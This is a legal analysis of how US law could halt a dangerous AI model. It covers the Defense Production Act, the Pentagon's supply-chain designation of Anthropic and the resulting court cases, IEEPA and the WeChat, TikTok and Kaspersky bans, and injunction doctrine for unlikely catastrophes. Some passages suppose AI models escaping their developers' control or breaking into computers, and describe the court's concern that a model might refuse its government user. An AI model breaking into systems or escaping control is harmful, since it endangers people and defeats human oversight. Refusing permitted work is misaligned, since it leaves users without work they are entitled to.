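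The Act's limit on controlling the civilian market has the same emphasis. The president may control the general distribution of a material in that market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the market enough to cause appreciable hardship. A nationwide limit on chips for large training runs would probably require these findings, but an order about one developer's cluster might not, because it would not control general distribution. Advanced chips may well be scarce enough for a president to make both findings, but a court might call the findings a pretext if his real concern was a dangerous model.

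Judges would also have little precedent to go on. Rozenshtein cites work by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, showing that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. He adds that the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of sweeping powers drawn from ambiguous statutes. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, was writing about forcing the company to supply Claude, and thought the broad allocation language arguably favoured the government on that question. An order to supply nothing would be further from the Act's usual purpose and so harder to defend.

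If the Act did not authorise a halt, the president would have trouble ordering one on his own authority. In 1952 President Truman had his commerce secretary seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution authorised his order. Two statutes, including the DPA, allowed the government to take property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. The DPA's requisition power has since lapsed, so a president could not use it to seize a data centre today. *Youngstown* does not prevent a president from using powers that Congress has granted, so whether he could order a halt under the DPA depends on the wording of Title I.

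Because disobeying a Title I order carries criminal penalties, a company would probably comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order. According to Rozenshtein, a judge could sometimes grant one within days. Even an order of doubtful legality might therefore stop a model briefly, which could be useful in an emergency.

### The president's claim and the December deadline

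Trump said in September 2026 that the DPA and existing national security laws already gave the government power to rein in AI threats. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported the claim along with experts' warnings that nobody had tested these laws against frontier models. Trump's claim is well supported when it comes to getting information and priority access to computing power, but much weaker if it means that the DPA allows the government to halt a model because it is dangerous.

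Phillips also reported that the Act was due to expire in December. By 5 December, no further extension had been reported. Congress has let the Act lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again from October to November 2025. Another lapse would remove the Title I powers but not the provisions on voluntary agreements, which are permanent.

Some legislators want to narrow the Act as well as renew it. H.R. 7688, introduced in March (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would limit any control of general civilian distribution to one year. The president could add up to 180 days after telling Congress that national defence required it. Under that limit, an allocation order could keep a model off the market while it was made safe, but not permanently.

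### The order to stop using Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had worked under them without identifying a supply-chain risk. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused Hegseth's ultimatum.

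At 3:47pm the next day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency in a post to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

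Within hours, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service. But these orders applied to the government and its contractors only as customers. Anthropic could still train Claude and sell it to everyone else, and Hegseth expected the company to keep serving the Pentagon during the transition.

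Lin also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. A stop order could therefore have shut down those copies only if it bound the Pentagon or the contractors running them, not just Anthropic.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March relied on two procurement laws. The older, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) can hear challenges to its use. Anthropic therefore brought two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one before Lin in California. Both asked judges to restrain the government's orders, and no party asked them to restrain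 Claude.

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The order barred the defendants from carrying out Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. In her final ruling on 27 August, she held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a prior hearing without showing that the matter was urgent. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it.

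The government's own conduct did much to undermine its case. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the memorandum justifying the formal designation, yet on 4 March, the day after it was issued, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. A judge would probably be just as suspicious of a government that used an emergency power against a dangerous model while still negotiating to buy it.

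Anthropic lost one claim before Lin, its *Youngstown* argument that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Telling federal agencies what to use is a much smaller claim of power than seizing private steel mills, which was the issue in *Youngstown*.

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the question under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses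 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found that Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and that this was enough to create a risk that the software would refuse to do what the Pentagon wanted.

The D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. But Lin concluded that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit held that he had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Unlike Lin, the D.C. Circuit also accepted that the need to move quickly justified excluding Anthropic before hearing from it.

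Judge Henderson, in dissent, read the 2018 law as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the majority's reading lets the government treat openly stated licence terms as a security threat. This is a serious drawback, but a law that required malice would poorly suit an AI system that is dangerous by accident. The majority's reading would let the Pentagon exclude such a system without proving that anybody meant harm.

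On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, even though Lin has struck down the section 3252 designation.

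## IEEPA, WeChat and TikTok: emergency powers over foreign software

Unlike the DPA, IEEPA gives the president an express power to prohibit, which he can use without a shortage of chips or a competing defence contract. But the Act covers only foreign threats and foreign interests, and its exemptions protect much of what people do with software. Those exemptions hindered President Trump's attempt in 2020 to ban two Chinese apps, WeChat and TikTok, from the United States.

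### From an emergency to a prohibition

Under IEEPA, the president first identifies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He then declares a national emergency over it. Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution, but he can veto the resolution. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about tariffs, Chief Justice Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect, including one declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier.

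The declaration allows the president, among other powers, to "regulate", "prevent or prohibit" transactions involving any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", provided that the person or property is subject to US jurisdiction. He need not hold a hearing first, and he usually delegates the details to a department. Anyone who wilfully breaks the resulting rules risks up to 20 years in prison.

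Two of the Act's exemptions matter for software. The president may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value. He also may not restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Congress added the second exemption in 1988, after the government seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and extended it in 1994 to new media such as CD-ROMs.

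A president can also rely on an emergency declared earlier. To act against WeChat and TikTok, Trump used one he had declared in May 2019 over communications technology from companies under the influence of foreign adversaries. As long as such an emergency remained in force, a president could ban a Chinese chatbot without first declaring a new one.

### Two bans that never took effect

Trump signed both orders on 6 August 2020. WeChat, a messaging, social media and payments app run by the Chinese company Tencent, had about 19 million regular users in the United States. TikTok, the video app owned by ByteDance, had more than 100 million. Trump said the Chinese Communist Party could obtain the data both apps collected and use the apps for censorship and disinformation.

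He gave the commerce secretary 45 days to list the forbidden transactions. The list, published on 18 September, barred app stores from distributing or updating the apps, and American firms from hosting them or carrying their traffic. It did not penalise people for merely using them. Because the orders bound the American suppliers on which both apps depended, they could work without cooperation from Tencent or ByteDance.

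A group of WeChat users had sued on 21 August, without Tencent, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On 19 September, a day before the ban was due to start, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler granted them a nationwide preliminary injunction. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), she found serious questions about whether the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. China blocks most Western alternatives, so many Chinese Americans had no other way to reach their families. The founder of a mental-health charity told her that many of its clients spoke little English and relied on no other online tool.

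Beeler accepted that national security was a significant interest, but found "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would serve it. She said officials could have barred the app from government devices instead, as Australia had done. On the record before her, she was not persuaded that the order exceeded the authority IEEPA grants.

Her reasoning would only partly apply to AI. Someone who loses one chatbot can usually switch to another, so the government could more easily show that people still had other ways to communicate. But the case also shows that an order against a foreign developer can fail even if the developer never appears in court, because its users can sue.

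TikTok and ByteDance brought their own case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on 18 September and asked for an injunction five days later. Judge Carl Nichols held a hearing on 27 September and blocked the app-store ban the same day, hours before it would have begun. His opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) relied on IEEPA's exemptions and did not decide the free-speech claim.

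The government argued that it was regulating only dealings between businesses. Nichols replied that the restrictions were meant to reduce the number of American users to zero, and so at least indirectly regulated their videos and messages. The government also argued that TikTok users' messages transferred something of value, because TikTok profited from them. Nichols pointed out that, by that logic, a posted letter would lose its protection because the mail carrier benefits from delivering it.

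Government lawyers objected that this reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone" for hostile foreign data services. Nichols conceded that the objection had some merit but found no support for it in the statute. He also took the threat from China seriously. As Lawfare observed at the time, his ruling concerned what the Act allowed and did not question the government's security interests.

In a separate case brought by TikTok users, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all the prohibitions on 30 October. Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, called her injunction "extraordinary" because it stopped a president's use of national-security emergency powers. On 7 December, Nichols extended his injunction to the remaining prohibitions. In his second opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), he added that the commerce secretary had acted arbitrarily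 by ignoring an obvious alternative. Trump had separately ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the ban would have applied even after a sale.

The judges stopped the WeChat order 44 days after Trump signed it and the TikTok order after 52, before any part of either took effect. They had time because the bans had delayed starting dates. If Trump had made the bans effective immediately, as Lutnick did with his letter to Anthropic in 2026, both apps could have been unavailable for weeks before a judge ruled. President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, so no appeals court decided whether the exemptions protected the apps.

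### A statute for TikTok

Biden's officials negotiated security terms with ByteDance in 2021 and 2022 but concluded that its offer was inadequate. Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed on 24 April 2024. It forbids companies to distribute, maintain or update a covered app in the United States, including through an app store or hosting service, and sets penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had 270 days to change owners, and the president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

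In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January, a week after hearing argument and two days before the deadline. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, then used intermediate scrutiny, one of the tests that the WeChat ban had failed. This test asks whether a law serves an important interest unrelated to speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. According to a passage quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*, the law served "an important Government interest unrelated to the suppression of free expression". That interest was preventing China from collecting data on 170 million Americans.

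Two differences from the WeChat case help explain the result. Congress had acted after years of investigation and failed negotiation, whereas Beeler had seen only modest evidence about WeChat itself. The law also let TikTok stay if ByteDance sold it, although nobody disputed that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible.

A government could ban an AI system in the same way, by basing the ban on something other than what the system says, such as stolen data or attacks on computers, and letting the service return once the danger has gone. The decision might not protect a ban on an American company's model, because the justices called their analysis "narrowly focused" and relied on TikTok's links to a foreign adversary. They also noted that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, whereas American developers do.

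Judges have upheld orders aimed at what code does, so developers who argue that their software is speech could still lose. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an injunction against posting a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs, because the injunction targeted the program's function and not any ideas it expressed. A government could use similar reasoning to defend banning a model because it can break into computers, but not banning one because of its political answers.

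The law against TikTok had little effect once the executive no longer wanted it, even though the Supreme Court had upheld it. TikTok went offline late on 18 January and came back the next day, after Trump, who was about to return to office, promised not to enforce the law. He formally suspended enforcement for 75 days on 20 January and then kept extending the suspension, although the statute allowed only one extension. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that she would not pursue them.

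The sale closed on 22 January 2026, almost five and a half years after Trump's first order. A new American joint venture took over, with Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX holding 15% each and ByteDance keeping just under 20%. Between the order and the sale, the app was unavailable to existing users for about half a day.

### The tariff ruling and new uses of IEEPA

On 20 February 2026, a month after the sale, the Supreme Court limited the president's use of IEEPA in trade. Trump had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" importation to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country, and six justices ruled that this power did not include a power to tax.

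Roberts, writing for all six on this point, treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as ordinary uses of the Act. A ban on dealings with a Chinese AI company would therefore be a familiar kind of use, although the exemptions would still apply. An order requiring American companies to submit their models for approval would be new. Roberts described the Act's powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and a company training a model in Texas for American customers fits that description poorly.

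Roberts and two other justices also applied the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and they refused to make an exception for emergencies. Three others thought that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A government claiming a new power over AI would face scepticism from both groups, though the Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

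The tariff case also shows that an emergency order that exceeds the president's powers can last for months, much longer than the TikTok ban did. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### Which AI systems could IEEPA reach?

**A purely domestic AI company** is mostly outside the Act. If engineers in San Francisco lose control of their own model, the threat does not come substantially from abroad. The government could argue that foreign spies might steal the model, or point to a foreign interest in the company's overseas customers or shareholders. Those arguments might support a ban on particular foreign dealings, but hardly an order to stop training or to stop serving Americans. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered whether the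 president could use IEEPA to make American developers submit models for review, and concluded that courts would probably reject such a stretched reading.

A Chinese chatbot is a much better target. It is foreign property, the threat can plausibly be foreign, and the government can forbid American app stores and cloud companies to support it. The difficulty is the exemptions, and it matters which TikTok judge's reading a court follows. Beetlestone looked at how the prohibitions affected the exchange of information. Under her approach, if a popular chatbot's answers count as informational materials, a ban on it would be vulnerable whatever the reason for the ban.

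In his second opinion, Nichols looked at what the government was trying to achieve. He suggested that shutting down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs with its newspapers might be lawful under IEEPA, while shutting it down to stop Russian propaganda would not be. On that test, the government could ban a chatbot for breaking into computers, since any loss of information would be incidental. The government would have more trouble banning a chatbot for giving people dangerous instructions, because instructions are information.

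A Treasury regulation excludes from the exemption material "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions". Nichols noted that people often make their TikTok videos before uploading them, so the exclusion would not have saved the ban. The government would have a stronger argument against a chatbot, which writes its answer only after the user asks. But Nichols later criticised the regulation for ignoring the word "indirectly" in the statute, and another judge might refuse to follow it.

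The exemption for personal communications would probably help a chatbot less than it helped TikTok. TikTok carries messages between people, while a chatbot user writes to a company's software. A user who pays for a subscription also transfers something of value to the other party to the exchange, not just to a carrier.

Published weights are the hardest target. The president could forbid Americans to pay the foreign developer or work with it, but people who already have the weights no longer need the developer. A downloadable file is also rather like the CD-ROMs that Congress exempted in 1994. The government could answer that weights are closer to a machine than to a publication, since hardly anyone reads them. It would still have to show that a foreigner had an interest in each copy, which is difficult if the developer has given up control. A federal appeals court has held that some ownerless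 code of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, was not property that the government could block.

### The Kaspersky ban

The 2019 emergency had a more durable result than the TikTok order. The Commerce Department used it to write standing rules for reviewing technology supplied by companies that a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Officials can investigate a product, give the supplier a chance to respond, and then prohibit the product or require safeguards.

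The first prohibition under these rules was against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives constant updates, so the department feared that the Russian government could use it to steal data or install malicious code. On 20 June 2024 the department announced that Kaspersky could not make new sales to Americans from 20 July or send updates to existing customers after 29 September. The company closed its American business and moved many customers to another firm's product.

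The final deadline of the Kaspersky ban came 101 days after its announcement, and the investigation had begun well before that. The ban applied to the company, its affiliates and firms reselling its software, but customers could lawfully keep using the software they already had. That permission made little difference, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

The same procedure would suit a Chinese chatbot, which depends on a running server much as antivirus software depends on updates. A downloaded model doesn't need its developer's server and would keep working after the developer left the market. The department would also have to respect IEEPA's exemptions, which were less of an obstacle with Kaspersky because people don't share videos or talk to each other through antivirus software.

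### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president another emergency power, one that does not depend on foreign ownership. After proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States, the president can close "any facility or station for wire communication". Congress added this power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with telephone and telegraph lines in mind.

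The argument for applying Section 706 to AI starts from the Act's definition of wire communication, which covers sending writing, pictures, sounds and signals by wire or cable, along with the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". A hosted model receives text by cable and sends text back, so a data centre that runs one could arguably count as a facility for wire communication. When critics complained in 2010 that a cybersecurity bill would create an internet "kill switch", Senator Joseph Lieberman defended the bill by saying that Section 706 already gave the president broader authority.

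If that reading is right, section 706 would be the fastest legal tool against a model hosted in the United States. The president would not need a plaintiff, a licence to revoke or a prior hearing. As with a DPA allocation order, he could address the order to the data centre's owner, regardless of who operated the model.

But a data centre does more than carry messages. The definition covers transmission between a point of origin and a point of reception, and a model that composes an answer is more naturally one of those points than part of the line between them. On that reading, the president could cut the cables to a data centre but could not forbid the company from continuing to train a model inside it. Closing a whole facility would also take down the systems of every hospital, bank or shop that used the same servers.

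The requirement of war is a more serious obstacle. The same section lets the president close radio stations in any "national emergency", but the power over wires requires an actual or threatened war. Congress evidently meant the condition for wires to be narrower. An attack by a hostile state using AI might meet that condition, but an American company losing control of its own model would not, however dangerous the model was.

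Judges would also be wary of finding a power over the AI industry in a wartime provision about telegraph lines, particularly after the tariff ruling. Ball and Frazier dismissed both the Communications Act and IEEPA as a basis for requiring review of models, though they did not discuss section 706. A temporary closure in wartime is closer to what Congress intended than a peacetime review system, so courts might uphold the power in that narrow case. A president who declared a threat of war mainly to switch off an American chatbot would probably lose in court.

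## How courts weigh unlikely catastrophes: colliders, released microbes and the hydrogen bomb

A president who invokes an emergency statute makes the first judgement about how serious a threat is, but when a private group or a state seeks an injunction, a judge has to weigh the danger directly. Judges do this routinely for polluted rivers and leaked trade secrets. They have far less practice with enormous but unlikely disasters, which many warnings about advanced AI describe.

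### Likely harm and possible harm

The modern federal test for preliminary injunctions comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups seeking to protect whales had won a preliminary injunction restricting the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, arguing that the Navy should have prepared an environmental impact statement first. The Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged. Under Chief Justice Roberts's opinion, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

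The second requirement matters most here. The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong legal claim needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, and Roberts rejected that as too lenient. Taken literally, his rule excludes most suits about catastrophes, because a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening is not likely, however many people it would kill. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, defended a sliding scale on which a very strong legal claim can make up for a lower likelihood of harm.

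The lower courts had found irreparable harm to be nearly certain, but the environmental groups still lost because senior officers swore that the restrictions would spoil training against enemy submarines. The appeals court had called the Navy's fears speculative. Roberts replied that judges should defer to the officers' predictions, and that the Navy could ask for relief before it became unable to train enough sailors.

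So the justices accepted the military's prediction of harm but required the plaintiffs to show that the harm they feared was likely. If the armed forces relied on an AI model, as the Pentagon relied on Claude, officers' sworn statements might defeat even a well-supported request to halt the model. The same deference would help the government if it requested the halt itself.

### Who can sue over a risk?

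Before a federal judge applies the four-part test, the plaintiff must show standing: an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy.

A risk can count as an injury if someone can measure it. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington considered a rule allowing continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. On one estimate, the rule gave each person about a 1-in-200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council had nearly half a million members, so the judges could infer that two to four of them would develop it because of the rule. That was enough to give the group standing, but it lost the case.

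This reasoning works because people develop cancer independently of one another, so a small risk to each member makes it very likely that somebody in a large group will fall ill. If a catastrophe that would kill everyone together also has a 1-in-200,000 chance of happening, the expected number of deaths among the members is the same, but there is a 199,999-in-200,000 chance that none of them is hurt. A judge who asks whether some member will probably be injured would find standing for the cancer risk but not for the catastrophe.

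On 21 March 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was about to start under the French-Swiss border. They alleged that its collisions might turn the Earth into a lump of exotic matter called a strangelet, create a black hole that would swallow the planet, or begin a runaway reaction involving particles called magnetic monopoles. CERN's own safety review had found no basis for these concerns.

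No law forbade switching on an unsafe collider, so the plaintiffs in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. Chief Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit on 26 September. She held that the collider was not a "major Federal action", because the United States had paid only $531 million towards it, less than 10% of its construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. She acknowledged that the scientific debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but held that NEPA was not meant to bring that debate into court.

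The collider had started 16 days earlier, on 10 September, and had since suffered malfunctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Atom smasher suit is dismissed*. A faulty electrical connection led to repairs that delayed the first collisions by more than a year.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 24 August 2010 in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2010), an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts. The judges held that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. They added that Wagner had never properly served CERN, so a ruling in his favour would not have affected the collider. The collider had already run at about half its full energy, as Zyga (2010) reported in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*.

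Opponents also failed in Europe. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there, and the European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt in a short email that gave no reasons. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) recounts these attempts and suggests that Illinois would have been a better place to sue. CERN had no immunity in American courts, and an Illinois court might have had personal jurisdiction because Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, was to handle about an eighth of the collider's data. But the collider was in Europe, and the judge could have enforced an order only against CERN's people and property in the United States.

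A plaintiff suing an American AI developer would avoid the problems of distance and immunity. The plaintiff could also quote the defendant's executives on the danger, as the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 did. An executive's stated probability of catastrophe is weaker evidence than a measured cancer rate, but it would make the fear harder to dismiss as the plaintiff's invention.

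### The arithmetic of a mistaken injunction

Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit proposed a way of comparing a judge's possible mistakes in *American Hospital Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd.* (1986), a case about a distributor of surgical staplers whose supplier had cut it off. A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction has incomplete evidence and may get it wrong either way. Posner's advice was to grant the injunction only if

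P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Harm to other people can be added to either side.

Suppose a distributor has a 40% chance of winning and would lose $10 million without the injunction, while the supplier would lose $5 million with it. Weighted by each party's chance of winning, the distributor's loss comes to $4 million and the supplier's to $3 million. The judge should therefore grant the injunction, even though the distributor will probably lose at trial.

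An unlikely catastrophe adds a second probability, the chance that the disaster happens before trial. This chance belongs in Hp, which becomes the size of the loss multiplied by that probability. It is separate from P, the chance of winning the lawsuit, which may depend on a point of consumer law.

In a hypothetical suit to halt an AI model that might kill all eight billion people on Earth, a judge who valued each life at only $1 million would put the loss at $8 quadrillion. In this example, the plaintiff has a 20% chance of winning, and a halt until trial would cost the developer $1 billion it could never recover.

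| Chance of disaster before trial | Hp | P × Hp | (1 − P) × Hd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $0.8 billion | Grant |
| 1 in 1 million | $8 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion | Grant |
| 1 in 1 billion | $8 million | $1.6 million | $0.8 billion | Refuse |

The two sides balance when the chance of disaster is one in two million. If the judge values a life at $10 million, they balance at one in 20 million. If the judge also counts all the people who would never be born, the plaintiff could win with a probability too small for any scientist to rule out. As Johnson says of the black-hole disaster, the harm "tends to swamp even tremendous probability discounting".

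Judges have good reasons to distrust this result. It depends on whether the probability is one in a million or one in a billion, and cross-examination cannot settle that for an event that has never happened. A losing plaintiff can always allege a larger disaster, and the developer can likewise argue that the halted model would have prevented a pandemic. Once both sides of the formula contain a vast speculative number, it no longer helps. Posner did not offer the formula as a new legal standard and warned against a "quantitative straitjacket". *Winter* also requires that harm be likely, so a judge who followed the arithmetic in the table would have to explain how a one-in-a-million harm meets that requirement.

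The bond that Rule 65(c) requires from the plaintiff also affects the comparison. Losses that the defendant can recover from the bond are no longer irreparable, so they don't count towards Hd. But few charities could secure a $1 billion bond, so requiring one would in effect deny them the injunction. Judges have sometimes set nominal bonds in environmental suits for this reason. The developer's losses then still count towards Hd, because a wrongly restrained defendant can usually recover no more than the amount of the bond.

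Courts sometimes restrain people because of a mere risk. Johnson cites protective orders against violent partners, which statutes authorise, and orders that stop employees from joining rival firms where they might reveal trade secrets. His best precedent for a suit about a physical disaster is a 1946 case from eastern Kentucky, *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* A mining company planned to remove the coal pillars that supported its tunnels, and a railway feared that the mountainside would slide onto its line. The trial judge refused an injunction because a slide would hit a train only through an unlikely coincidence. The Sixth Circuit reversed, saying that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

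Read literally, that sentence would require judges to stop the trains too, but the facts of the case were less extreme. The trial judge had found that removing the pillars would probably make the ground slip, so the main doubt was whether a slide would reach the railway and whether a train would be passing when it did. The danger from the collider, by contrast, depended on physics that nobody had observed. A case about an AI system that had already broken into outside computers would be closer to the mine case, at least if the plaintiff feared more break-ins rather than the end of the world.

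### The frost bacteria and the missing review

In September 1983, when cases like the mine case were still rare, three environmental groups and two individuals found a way to stop a risky experiment without proving that it was dangerous. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to treat crops with bacteria they had altered to not trigger frost. The experiment would have been the first deliberate release of genetically engineered organisms to be carried out with approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The university needed that approval because it received NIH money for genetic research.

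The opponents sued under NEPA, the law Wagner and Sancho later used. Judge John Sirica blocked the experiment in May 1984, about a week before it was due to begin. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), he wrote that the court had no "desire, authority, or competence" to speculate about the hazards of genetic engineering. His only task was to decide whether officials should have prepared an environmental impact statement.

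The D.C. Circuit upheld that part of his order the following year in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Judge Skelly Wright based his opinion on the NIH's own records. In 1976 the agency had identified the spread of altered organisms as a potential hazard and warned that ending an experiment would not stop an organism that was already multiplying. Yet the minutes of its advisory committee dealt with the subject in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. According to that sentence, few of the bacteria carried away by wind or insects would survive, but nobody had considered what the survivors might do.

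Wright quoted a congressional report that described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk", but he did not have to estimate the probability or the consequences. He held that going ahead without an adequate review would itself be a serious and irreparable injury, so the injury was certain however unlikely the ecological damage was.

The university objected that NEPA binds only federal agencies. Wright answered that the university could not lawfully run the experiment without a valid approval, and that an inadequate review made the approval invalid. This reasoning would help against an AI developer that needed a federal permit, but not against a company that trains a model with its own money and without needing permission. Sirica had refused to block NIH reviews of experiments that private companies submitted voluntarily, because he doubted his jurisdiction over them.

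The remedy was also limited. The university had to wait until the NIH completed a proper assessment, after which the experiment could go ahead unchanged. Wright lifted Sirica's wider ban on NIH approval of such releases. In March 1986 another judge in Washington upheld a federal permit for the company Advanced Genetic Sciences to test altered bacteria (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, 1986).

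Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result in *Heckler* but was troubled by how the experiment's opponents had brought their challenge. The Foundation on Economic Trends had ignored the NIH's invitation to comment and gone to court later, when its objections would cause more delay. The NIH's scientists had first backed the experiment by seven votes to five, with two abstentions, and then by 19 to none after the applicants cut it from six sites to one. MacKinnon thought organisms very similar to ones already living in the fields would seem to pose no risk. He warned that it would be "a national catastrophe" if lawsuits like this one crippled genetic engineering.

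*Winter* has since weakened the opponents' strategy. Roberts pointed out that the plaintiffs' underlying claim was that the Navy had to prepare an impact statement, not that it had to stop using sonar. If they proved that claim, a judge could order the Navy to write the statement without stopping the training. His reasoning relied on a serious threat to national security, so it does not rule out every *Heckler* injunction, but an AI developer with military customers would cite it.

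### The hydrogen bomb article

The US government had a much easier time in 1979, when it asked a judge to prevent a catastrophe at least as hard to quantify. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had prepared an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February the magazine sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer told them the magazine would publish unless they promptly obtained a restraining order.

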